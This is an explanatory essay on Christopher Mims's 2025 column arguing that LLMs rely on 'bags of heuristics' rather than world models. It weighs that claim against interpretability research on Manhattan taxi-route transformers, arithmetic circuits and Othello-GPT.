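# Christopher Mims's 2025 column on AI and "bags of heuristics": the argument, its evidence and the replies

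## What the column argued

On 25 April 2025 The Wall Street Journal published *We Now Know How AI 'Thinks'*, a column by its technology columnist Christopher Mims. It concerned large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT, which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Mims argued that LLMs rely on a vast stock of heuristics, rules of thumb that give a right or nearly right answer in a limited range of cases. He said they lack a world model, an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and changes. He therefore doubted predictions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that human-level AI was imminent.

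The dispute predates Mims's column and is partly about words. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, report that researchers have heated conversations in which it is unclear what they are arguing about, because they use "world model" in several senses.

### The argument in steps

Mims opens with his conclusion and then works back to the evidence. In logical order, the argument runs like this:

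1. LLMs "simulate intelligence" by learning an enormous number of heuristics and applying them selectively to whatever they receive.
2. People and animals do something different. They build world models, which include cause and effect.
3. For years nobody could check what an LLM was doing, since engineers train these networks instead of programming them, and even the makers could not read the result. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations, now gives some view of the inside. In arithmetic, games and navigation, that view shows heuristics.
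4. Heuristics would account for several familiar weaknesses. LLMs struggle with tasks slightly outside their training. They are massive because they have to store an endless list of rules and can't compress it into a mental model. They need far more examples than a person does because deriving all those rules means seeing every combination of words, images or board positions, over and over.
5. The same mechanism might explain why different companies' models seem to "think" alike and are converging on one level of performance, which "might be plateauing".
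6. So there is reason to doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Mims equates with human-level ability, is near. AI researchers have been wrong about this before.

Mims doesn't dismiss the technology. He calls LLMs "undeniably impressive" and expects them to change people's lives even if the forecasts prove premature.

Mims cites no source for the contrast with people and animals, though there are some in cognitive science. Li and colleagues trace the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality to anticipate events, and to the discovery of nerve cells in rats that map the animal's surroundings. This supports the claim that brains contain world models, but it doesn't show that they work without heuristics. The researcher Mims relies on most thinks that people use both.

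### Looking inside a model

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. LLMs are built on a type of network called a transformer, which assigns each token a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer based on the surrounding tokens. It uses the final list at the last position to compute a probability for each token that could come next. One run through the layers, called a forward pass, yields one token. Writing a paragraph takes many passes, each of which uses the tokens that earlier passes produced.

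If an LLM has a world model, it must lie somewhere in those lists of numbers. Researchers look for it with probes, simple classifiers trained to read some fact from the model's internal activity while leaving the model unchanged. Jacob Andreas, an AI researcher at MIT whom Mims quotes at the end of the column, described an example in a lecture. Andreas (2024), in *Language Models as World Models*, took texts about pouring coloured liquids between beakers and tested whether a probe could recover what each beaker held after a series of instructions. It did so about 75% of the time, modestly better than the 63% achieved by assuming that nothing ever changes. In text adventure games, where the facts concern doors, rooms and objects, the probe reached 95 to 97%. The models were small and dated from around 2019.

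The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier could learn to parse the story from scratch, and its success would then reveal little about the LLM. Even a simple probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers make causal interventions, in which they change or delete part of the model's internal activity and check whether the output changes as predicted. Andreas reports that such edits changed the models' text in predictable ways.

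Critics of the beaker test pointed out that tracking only which beakers had been emptied is enough to achieve most of the probe's score, and Andreas accepted the point. He thought language models probably use surface cues alongside some deeper model-building. Mims mentions no findings of this sort. He says the engineers who believe in world models cite fluent prose and apparent reasoning, which are the weaker part of their case.

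### Mitchell's two essays

Mims got the phrase "bag of heuristics" from Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute and published two essays on LLMs and world models in February 2025. She got it from a group of student researchers, who used it in 2024 to describe what they found inside a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Specialists had been using it for some months, and the podcast episode *Jacob Andreas* (2024) has a segment on it. A "bag" here is a large, unordered collection of rules that together produce the answer. Keyon Vafa of Harvard, whose study of a network trained on Manhattan taxi directions is the column's main evidence, told Mims that hearing the phrase "unlocked something" for him.

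Mitchell begins *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) with older systems that had learned shortcuts. One network that classified photographs of skin lesions tended to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers were more common in the malignant training images. Another had mastered the video game Breakout but played far worse when researchers moved the paddle a few pixels. Mitchell asks whether LLMs have moved beyond such shortcuts or have only learned more of them, in greater detail.

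Mitchell found no agreed definition of a world model, so she combined several from the literature. One of these, "internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world", also appears almost word for word in Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). Under Mitchell's stricter definition, a world model captures something causal about the world and is relevant to the tasks the system performs. It is also abstract, or compressed, unlike a large set of statistical associations, and efficient, so the system can get answers from it without much work.

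Much of Mitchell's verdict depends on this demanding standard. The Othello network's internal record of the board met the criteria of causality and relevance. Mitchell was unconvinced at first, but she and her collaborators had tried to refute the later evidence for that record and failed. It remained unclear whether the record was also abstract and efficient, and the students' finding of many local rules was evidence that it was not. She compared the result to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles moving on circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' positions fairly well.

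In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Mitchell writes that the claim that LLMs develop abstract world models is "not yet supported by strong evidence". This leaves open the possibility that such models exist but haven't been found, and she grants "some evidence" for them in networks trained on narrow domains such as chess and mazes. She also makes two concessions that weaken the contrast Mims draws: today's LLMs are clearly much less brittle than the older networks, and people probably also rely on a mix of abstract models and bags of heuristics. She guesses that limited memory, speed and energy force people to abstract, while a large network has room to store rules one by one. Mims gives a similar explanation of why LLMs are so big.

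### From a conjecture to "We Now Know"

The claim was stated with more certainty as it was repeated. The students conjectured about one small game-playing network. Mitchell extended the idea to LLMs, writing that their remaining brittleness was "possibly due to a similar reliance on bags of heuristics". Mims fairly reports her view that it "seems possible" that models develop such bags. Yet near the top of the column he states in his own voice, without a hedge, that today's AIs work this way, and the headline presents this as something "we now know". Editors usually write newspaper headlines, so that wording may not be his.

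Sorting the column's claims by who stands behind them makes the difference plainer.

| Claim | Who stands behind it | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| A network trained on Manhattan directions had an impossible internal map, and did badly once roads closed | Vafa and colleagues, from an experiment | Stated as fact |
| Models use separate rules for multiplying numbers in different ranges | "Some studies", which Mims doesn't name | "show" |
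| LLMs develop bags of heuristics | Mitchell | "seems possible" |
| Heuristics explain failures outside the training data | Vafa, as an interpretation | "could go a long way to explaining" |
| Heuristics explain the models' size | Mims | "suggests why" |
| Heuristics explain the hunger for data | Mims | "might also help explain" |
| Heuristics explain why companies' models converge | Mims | "might also explain" |
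| The architecture is fundamentally limited | Mims, summing up the research | "suggests" |

The experimental findings come first and concern particular tasks. The claims about the future of AI are mostly Mims's own inferences. He marks most of them with "might" and "suggests", but a reader who has just read the headline and the confident opening could easily miss the shift from reporting to inference.

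His inference about convergence is the weakest. He cites no study that connects it to heuristics, and there are more ordinary explanations, such as rival companies training similar networks on much the same text. Even if convergence were real, it would not favour heuristics over world models, because two systems that had each built a good model of the same world would also resemble one another.

### The case for world models

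The opposing argument starts from the training task. Its best-known statement comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, whom Mitchell quotes in her first essay. He made it in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, the day after the release of GPT-4, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). In Sutskever and Huang's *AI Today and Vision of the Future* (2023), Sutskever concedes that a network predicting the next word may look as if it is only learning statistical correlations. But he argues that to capture those correlations really well, the network has to represent the process that produced the text. "This text is actually a projection of the world," he says, and the better the network predicts the text, the more precisely it represents that world.

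He gives the example of a detective novel in which the detective, on the last page, is about to name the murderer. Anyone who reliably predicts that name must have followed the clues, the characters and their motives. He also points to an early OpenAI experiment in which a network learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The researchers found a single neuron that tracked whether the review was favourable, though nobody had trained the network to judge that. Li and colleagues treat this neuron as a small world model of the reviewer's state of mind.

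Others reject the inference. Mitchell cites Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who attributes LLMs' success mostly to "approximate retrieval" from a huge memory. She also cites Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who together with the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that a system trained on language alone could never approximate human intelligence. In a 2022 survey, language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

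Sutskever's argument is persuasive about what near-perfect prediction would require. It is less persuasive about what a particular network has learned, because a network may predict well by using many partial rules. Li and colleagues note that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and few people would say that it had a model of the game. No such table could hold all of English, so an LLM has to compress. Mims and Sutskever disagree about how far this compression goes. Mims holds that LLMs can't compress their rules into a mental model as a person can, while Sutskever thinks that training does this.

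### Andreas's ranking

Andreas thinks both sides are wrong to treat having a world model as a yes-or-no question. The "recent essay" that Mims quotes is Andreas's "Language models, world models, and human model-building", which was about nine months old when the column appeared. Its ranking sorts models by the questions they can answer, as Mitchell summarises it and as Andreas presented it in his 2024 lecture. His example is the solar system.

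The bottom level is a look-up table, a list of memorised answers to a fixed set of questions. The next is a map. A map of the planets can be used to answer questions that nobody wrote down in advance, such as how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury is, but it doesn't show where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank that moves the planets along their orbits, can show this, as well as when they will next line up. Its orbits are fixed in the metal, so anyone who wants to know what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places would have to take it apart. A simulator can handle that and almost any other "what if" because it computes the motions from the laws of physics, but it takes far more resources to build, set up and run.

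Andreas places LLMs "somewhere between maps and orreries" when they generate ordinary text. An experiment on stored facts shows the limitation. Researchers can edit a model's internal activity so that it treats Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as the head of Apple, but the edit doesn't change what the model represents about Google. Andreas likens this to cutting out a piece of a map and pasting it elsewhere, which doesn't make the rest consistent. He adds that LLMs may begin to move up the ranking when they have tools or can write out intermediate steps. On that view, the same network can rank higher or lower depending on how many forward passes it uses to answer a question. Mims mentions "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps, only as something that has convinced "some observers" that AGI has arrived.

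Mitchell applies the ranking more cautiously. Researchers have found spatial patterns in models' representations of place names, and she counts these as maps. She counts models' ability to keep track of who is doing what in a story as something like an orrery. She knows of little evidence for simulators in models.

Li and colleagues have since turned the map into a test. Let *w* be a state of the world, α(*w*) the data it gives rise to, and *f*₁ the part of the network that turns data into internal activity. The network contains a world model if some simple function *g* reads a simplified picture of the world, φ(*w*), from that activity:

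φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*)))

To keep this from being trivial, they count the world model as learned only if no equally simple function could have extracted the same picture directly from the data. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough geography, so a map inside an LLM may have already been in its training data, in which case it would not count as learned. The definition doesn't require any ability to simulate, so a network could satisfy it and still fall short of Mitchell's standard.

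Mims closes with an optimistic point from Andreas, that researchers will improve language models by understanding their limitations. Although the ranking bears directly on the argument, the column doesn't mention it. If world models come in degrees, a network with heuristics could still have a world model of some kind, and one with a map might still be unable to reason about causes. Andreas says in the abstract of a 2025 workshop talk, *Language Models as World Models?*, that the dispute is partly about terminology but that its most important questions are empirical.

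## Does the Manhattan taxi model lack a map?

The column's main evidence is an experiment that Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers from scratch on driving directions in Manhattan. The networks have the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but never processed any English. Each training example was an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, ending with a "stop" token. The networks never received the underlying street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

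Mims writes about one AI. There were three, and they differed in the routes they learned from:

- The shortest-path model had 2.9 million routes, each the shortest way between two places where a real taxi had picked up and dropped off a passenger.
- The noisy-shortest-path model had 31 million routes between such places, with simulated traffic that changed which way was best.
- The random-walk model had 91 million routes that wandered through the city, turning at random.

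On new trips, between 96 and 99% of the models' routes were legal. The shortest-path model usually found the best route too. Mims overstates the result when he reports 99% accuracy "between any two points in the borough", because that figure applies to trips like those in the training data. When the researchers picked origins and destinations uniformly at random, only 65 to 80% of the routes were legal.

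### Testing for a map from the outside

The simplest check is whether each turn a model outputs is legal. All three models scored nearly 100%, but the check is easy to pass. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that keeps no record of the board and picks one of the seven columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

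They wanted tests that such a program would fail. Let *q* be a taxi's situation, meaning its current intersection and its destination, and let *s* be any route that leads there. A model has recovered the map if, for every *q* and every such *s*,

*L*(city, *q*) = *L*(model, *s*)

The left side is the set of onward routes that the streets allow. The right side is the set that the model allows, which in practice means the routes where it gives every turn a probability above 1%.

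The compression test compares two routes to the same situation. Suppose one taxi drives north and then east, another drives east and then north, and both end up at the same corner, bound for the same hotel. The same onward routes are now legal for both. The researchers sampled 30 onward routes from the model for the first taxi, and the model failed if it disallowed any turn in those routes for the second.

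The distinction test compares two taxis in different situations, where some onward routes are legal for one and illegal for the other. Recall is the share of these real differences that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of differences in the model's behaviour that match real ones. A model with a perfect map would score 1.00 on every measure.

| Model | Legal next turn | Position read by a probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
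|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The two models trained on efficient routes did badly on both tests. The random-walk model distinguished different situations almost perfectly, but half the time it treated the same situation differently depending on how the taxi had arrived. That share depends heavily on the 1% cut-off. The random-walk model's compression score was 0.16 with a cut-off of 10% and 0.79 with a cut-off of 0.01%, with almost no loss in distinction. The other two models scored poorly on distinction at every cut-off.

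The impossible map came from a separate exercise, in which the researchers sampled 6,400 random trips from a model and fed the routes to a program that started with Manhattan's real intersections and no streets. The program drew the real streets where a route was legal and invented a street where the model made an illegal turn, choosing the one that let the rest of the route run legally for as long as possible. Although this method favoured the model, the map still had streets passing over other streets and streets labelled north-west that ran east. As a control, the researchers randomly corrupted correct routes at the same error rate. The map drawn from those looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors weren't just random.

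Still, the drawing is a reconstruction from the model's output, not something extracted from inside the network. Mims's caption nevertheless calls it the map that an AI made up "in its own 'mind'".

### What the detours did

Vafa and colleagues also tested what happens when a driver has to leave the planned route. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's proposed turn with another legal one. The replacement was either random or, in the "adversarial" version, the one the model ranked lowest.

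Mims writes that the team "blocked just 1% of the virtual Manhattan's roads" and that performance plummeted. In the experiment, each proposed turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, but the model could use the same street later, so no road was closed. The wording may come from Vafa, who spoke of closing "just 1 percent of the possible streets" in MIT's press release *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024).

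More seriously, the result holds for only some of the models. At the 1% rate, the shortest-path model's share of legal routes fell from 99% to 69% with random detours and 66% with adversarial ones. The noisy-shortest-path model also did much worse, but the random-walk model stayed at 99 to 100%. Even when the researchers replaced half of its turns, at least 93% of the random-walk model's routes were legal. Only when they replaced 75% of its turns did the share drop sharply, to 74% with random detours and 51% with adversarial ones.

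The results suggest that the shortest-path model hardly ever recovered from even one detour. Its training routes averaged a little under 40 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would disturb about a third of them, and about a third of the routes failed. Mims's point about mental flexibility fairly describes that model.

But the map in the paper's main figure comes from the random-walk model. The column doesn't distinguish the three models, so a reader will assume that the one with the nonsensical map also failed when a few roads were closed. In fact, the random-walk model handled the closures. The press release had already stated that training on random sequences produced more accurate world models.

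Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested two existing Othello networks. The network trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on distinction. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and it completed only about two-thirds of its games legally when the researchers replaced 1% of its moves.

### The one test of LLMs

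None of these networks is an LLM in the ordinary sense. The paper's only test of LLMs used seating puzzles with three people and three seats. Knowing that A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2 gives the same full arrangement as knowing that B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3. A model that has worked out the arrangement should therefore accept and reject the same further statements in both cases.

GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but it scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The other seven LLMs, including versions of Llama and Qwen, scored between 0.08 and 0.53 on compression.

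This is the most direct evidence in the paper for what Mims says about LLMs, and it's fairly weak. The researchers had no access to the models' token probabilities, so they asked in prompts whether a statement was possible. For each of 100 situations they tried five statements, and one inconsistent answer counted as failure. The result shows that GPT-4's judgements were inconsistent, but not whether it had failed to work out the arrangement or had worked it out and then misjudged a statement about it. All eight models are also several generations old now.

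### Looking for the map inside

The taxi tests have the same ambiguity. A driver may take a wrong turn because the map is bad, or because the map is good but the driver is mistaken about the car's position on it. Vafa preferred the first explanation. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), he said that the model "didn't really have any kind of conception of Manhattan".

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas reported in *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026) that they could identify the taxi's position from the random-walk model's internal activity. For each intersection, they averaged this activity over many visits and subtracted the overall average. This gave them a direction in the model's internal space that stands for that intersection, which researchers call a feature. On new rides, they identified the taxi's position by finding the feature that most closely matched the model's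 activity. For 99.6% of the intersections, this was right at least 90% of the time.

By itself that added little, since Vafa and colleagues' own probe had read the position with 99% accuracy. A map must also include the connections between places, so Beckmann and colleagues trained a probe for each compass direction to predict which intersection the taxi would reach by going that way. They tested the probes at intersections the probes hadn't been trained on, and included turns the taxi never took. The probes predicted the correct intersection for 89.2% of the legal turns.

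They then checked whether the model uses this information. They took a taxi that was one move from its destination and edited the model's internal activity, subtracting the feature for the true intersection and adding the feature for another intersection next to the destination. If the model navigates by its encoded position, its next turn should be correct for the false position. The turn was correct for that position in 93% of 200 trials, compared with none without the edit and 8% when the researchers used randomly chosen intersections. Across the whole city, the edit succeeded more than half the time at 94% of the intersections where they could try it.

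The model also has a signal for the direction of the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they removed it, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but on the longest trips the share that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%. Choosing legal turns and heading toward the destination are separate abilities in this network, which is hard to reconcile with Vafa's remark. The network has a map in Andreas's sense, though it's less clear that a separate feature for every corner is as compressed as Mitchell's definition requires.

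### Getting lost on a correct map

The explanation for the errors starts with how the network stores the map. Its internal activity at each step is a list of 1,600 numbers, or a point in a space with 1,600 dimensions. At most 1,600 directions can be at right angles to each other, but the model has features for more than 4,500 intersections. Most of the variation among those features lies in only 244 dimensions. Storing many features in a small shared space is called superposition.

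The features interfere with one another because each is on average only 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour, so activity that represents one intersection partly activates the features for others. This does no harm while the signal for the true position is strong. When that signal weakens or the background noise grows, the feature for a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the model then favours turns that are legal there but may not exist where the taxi is.

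Many of these errors have no consequences. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar features, so when the model confuses two of them, it often still makes a legal turn. The model also uses its record of recent positions, which can correct an error a few steps later.

This mechanism was especially likely to fail in the reconstruction exercise. The shortest legal route to the destination had a median length of 32 moves, compared with 9 in the training data. The model takes indirect routes, like those it was trained on, so on a long trip it may have made 60 moves and still be 20 from its destination. Being so far away after so many moves hardly ever happens in the training data. Such cases made up about 5% of the moments in the reconstruction trips but accounted for 57% of the illegal turns.

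Beckmann and colleagues attribute about half of the illegal turns to interference between similar features. In another 29%, the position signal had become so weak that the strongest competing signal was for an unrelated intersection. Another 16% came late in long rides, when a signal to abandon the ride had become active.

If a weak position signal is the problem, strengthening it should help. The researchers added the feature for the true intersection after every move, and the share of reconstruction trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. With adversarial detours at the 75% rate, success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains support the explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour trips still failed, even with the correct position supplied at every step.

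They also question what the compression test measures. They examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, both routes led the model to encode the same, correct intersection. Then they kept pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The score was 0.98 when the destination was one to four moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away. A low score therefore seems to reflect how hard the rest of the trip is, rather than a failure to recognise that two routes have reached the same place.

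This makes the compression score weaker evidence that the model lacks a map. The score is still meaningful, because a model that gets lost on long trips is unreliable whatever the cause.

### The models that did lack one

Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on the other two models, and here the column fares better.

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
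|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Street connections recovered by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections whose exact set of legal turns is readable | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Error when researchers steer with the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Success with adversarial detours at the 75% rate | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

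Both models trained on efficient routes had usable information about direction but poor information about their location. That is close to Mims's description of a system that works well on familiar trips but has learned little that would help on others.

The figures of 12.7% and 17.1% count only the intersections that pass a high bar, and they depend on the averaging method. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, an ordinary probe identified the position 92% of the time, close to the 91% that Vafa and colleagues had found, compared with 54% for the averaging method. So that model does contain information about position. But editing the position with the probe's directions worked only about a fifth of the time, and the probes for street connections also did badly, so the model has at best fragments of a map.

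### Architecture or training data

Mims concludes that there is "something fundamentally limiting about the underlying architecture". His main example, the Manhattan taxi model, is poor evidence for that. The noisy-shortest-path and random-walk models have the same architecture and the same size, 1.5 billion parameters. The noisy-shortest-path model even had more training, about 8.4 billion tokens against 4.7 billion, because it was trained on its smaller dataset five times. Only the random-walk model ended up with a map, so the architecture alone can't explain why the other didn't.

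The most likely reason is the training routes. Efficient drivers stick to good streets, and their routes never include what happens after a wrong turn. A random walk goes all over the city, and a model then has to keep track of its position to predict the next legal turn. The random-walk dataset also had three times as many routes, so the effects of variety and quantity are hard to separate.

*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment that points the same way. The researchers trained small GPT-2 networks on four-by-four grids whose squares had new names each time. The network trained on random walks built a coordinate system, and it still completed loops correctly when the researchers erased its record of past moves from the eighth layer on. Networks trained to produce shortest paths depended on that record in every layer.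 The random-walk network also used a rule of thumb, favouring a reversal of its last move when it had seen only a few steps, and relied on its map once it had seen more, so one network can evidently contain both a map and a rule of thumb. However, the two kinds of network differed in task as well as data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

A better argument against the architecture than the column's is that a transformer can use every earlier token, so nothing forces it to condense the past into a compact summary of the current situation. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* and propose training the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. They trained smaller networks on the random-walk routes, with six passes through the data instead of the one Vafa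 and colleagues used. With random detours at the 75% rate, 85% of routes were legal after ordinary training and 95% after the new method. The compression score rose from 0.65 to 0.71.

Beckmann and colleagues found smaller differences when they ran Vafa and colleagues' original tests on the same networks: 0.52 against 0.56 on compression, and 77.5% against 78.5% with adversarial detours. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) change the training objective in a different way and also report more legal routes and more robustness on the Manhattan data. Both methods leave the transformer's architecture unchanged when it generates routes. If they work, the weakness comes at least partly from how people usually train transformers.

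It is unclear how much of this carries over to LLMs. Manhattan has a fixed number of corners, and the same turn at a given corner always leads to the same place. Few subjects that people discuss with an LLM are like that. The shortest-path model's bad map doesn't show that GPT-4 had a bad map of anything, nor does the random-walk model's good map show that today's LLMs have good ones.

The gap between having information and using it does seem to occur in LLMs. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models played games that required them to estimate something they couldn't see. The researchers read a model's estimate from its internal activity and calculated what a player acting on it could have earned. The model earned less than that, even when it had put its estimate into words.

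It's also unclear which kind of route ordinary text resembles. Much published writing is like the efficient routes, since writers tend to leave out their failed attempts. But LLMs also train on arguments, corrections and questions from people who are stuck, which are more like routes with wrong turns.

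## Are many small rules the opposite of an algorithm?

Apart from the taxi routes, the column's evidence about how models work comes from arithmetic. It claims that models multiply with separate rules for different ranges of numbers. The most likely source for this is *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), which has "bag of heuristics" in its subtitle. The paper examines whether LLMs do arithmetic by a general method, like the pencil-and-paper method children learn, or recall answers from their training data.

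### How Llama subtracts 68 from 226

Nikankin and colleagues studied four LLMs: Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B from Meta, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They give the most detail on Llama3-8B and report similar results for the other three.

The researchers first looked for the parts of the network that matter for arithmetic. They gave the model a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activity of one component with its activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the model's answer shifted toward 38, the component was important. A few components copy the numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, and layers in the second half of the network work out the answer there. The parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

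Next they examined the neurons in those later layers. A neuron is a unit that activates on certain inputs and then makes certain output tokens more likely. About 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for each of the four operations. The researchers plotted which pairs of numbers activated each neuron and compared the result with a list of simple rules, such as "the first number is even" or "the answer lies in this range". They counted an overlap above 60% as a match, and 91% of the top neurons matched at least one rule.

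To test whether the model relies on these rules, the researchers deleted all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting just 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their rules applied to the given problem, brought accuracy close to zero.

The subtraction 226 − 68 shows how rough rules can produce an exact answer. One neuron in the study is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, which leaves 31 candidates. Suppose a second neuron responds to answers ending in 8 and a third to answers between 140 and 160. Only 158 fits all three rules. Each neuron makes the answers that fit its rule slightly more likely without ruling out the rest, so 158 receives the most support.

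This differs from the column's picture of one rule for each range of numbers, because many overlapping rules contribute to every answer. The study concludes that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". Llama3-8B handles the roughly half a million additions of whole numbers with results up to 1,000 using 3,200 rule neurons and a few supporting components. That is a good deal of compression, though the model makes some errors. These errors don't come from missing rules. In a sample of 100 problems, those the model got wrong had more applicable rules on average than those it got right, but the rules gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

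Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture, which is close to Mims's conclusion. But they note that the models they studied read a number such as 226 as a single token. Column arithmetic works on separate digits, so a model that reads one digit at a time might have learned a different method. They also acknowledge that people chose the categories of rules, and different categories might have revealed more order. They tested only immediate answers, without written working.

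### Adding on a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99, and they describe the method they found as an algorithm.

They found that the models represent a number *a* roughly as

helix(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)], with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

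The first entry is the number's position along a line. Each value of *T* adds a cosine and a sine, which together act like the hand of a clock with *T* hours. On the ten-hour clock, the hand points the same way for 6, 36 and 86, so this clock tracks the last digit. The matrix *C* converts the nine entries into the model's internal activity.

To add two numbers, the model starts each clock's hand at the first number and turns it by the angle for the second. For 36 + 59, the hand of the ten-hour clock starts at 6, advances nine hours and stops at 5. The hand of the hundred-hour clock stops at 95. In principle the hundred-hour clock would be enough for this sum, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a little noise would make them hard to distinguish. They are farther apart on the faster clocks.

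The researchers tested this on GPT-J by replacing the model's activity for the first number with a reconstruction from the nine entries. The reconstruction restored the correct answer almost as well as the real activity, scoring 7.2 against 8.3 on a measure of how strongly the model favoured that answer. A general-purpose summary of the same size scored 6.1. But they couldn't isolate the step in which the model combines the two numbers, and they say the clock may be one of several methods the model uses. The clock explained less of Llama3.1-8B's behaviour than of the other models', and it explained multiplication, the operation Mims mentions, less well.

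Researchers have also traced the sum 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku, an LLM from Anthropic. One path estimates that the answer is near 92, while a parallel path uses the final 6 and 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the component that detects the 6, the model answered 98, so the last digit changed but the approximate size did not.

The model also uses its component for "6 plus 9" outside written sums, for example when it predicts the year in a citation of a journal's volume 36 and has to add the volume number to a year ending in 9. A rule that works in both settings is less brittle than the column's description suggests. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one, which is not what they had observed.

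These three accounts describe much the same computation at different levels. A neuron that follows the ten-hour clock is most active when the answer has a certain last digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would label it a remainder rule. Their range rules correspond to Haiku's rough estimate. Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models can't be the main reason for the difference. Some disagreement remains, because Nikankin and colleagues regard clock-like patterns as only part of the mechanism, and a few important components in Haiku, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, don't fit any clock.

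Combining a range with a last digit is also a sound method, because only one number in any ten consecutive whole numbers has a given last digit. Whether that counts as an algorithm depends partly on how the word is defined, but models differ measurably in how reliably they carry it out. GPT-J got only 80.5% of the two-digit sums right, while Llama3.1-8B got 98%.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

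In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so it is hard for a person to follow a game from a list of moves.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C5, and the network received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Its preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, which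 removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on new games was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activity. Simple linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. More powerful probes, which were small neural networks, cut the error to 1.7%, but they might have computed the board state themselves instead of reading it from the network. This became less likely when the researchers altered the network's activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

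The linear probes failed because the researchers had trained them to classify discs as black or white, while the network represents each disc as "mine" or "theirs" relative to the player about to move. The network plays both sides, so its code for a black disc reverses every turn. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda noticed neurons that responded to one pattern of colours on odd moves and the reverse pattern on even moves. Using the "mine" and "theirs" labels, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) read the board with about 99.5% accuracy using linear probes in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*.

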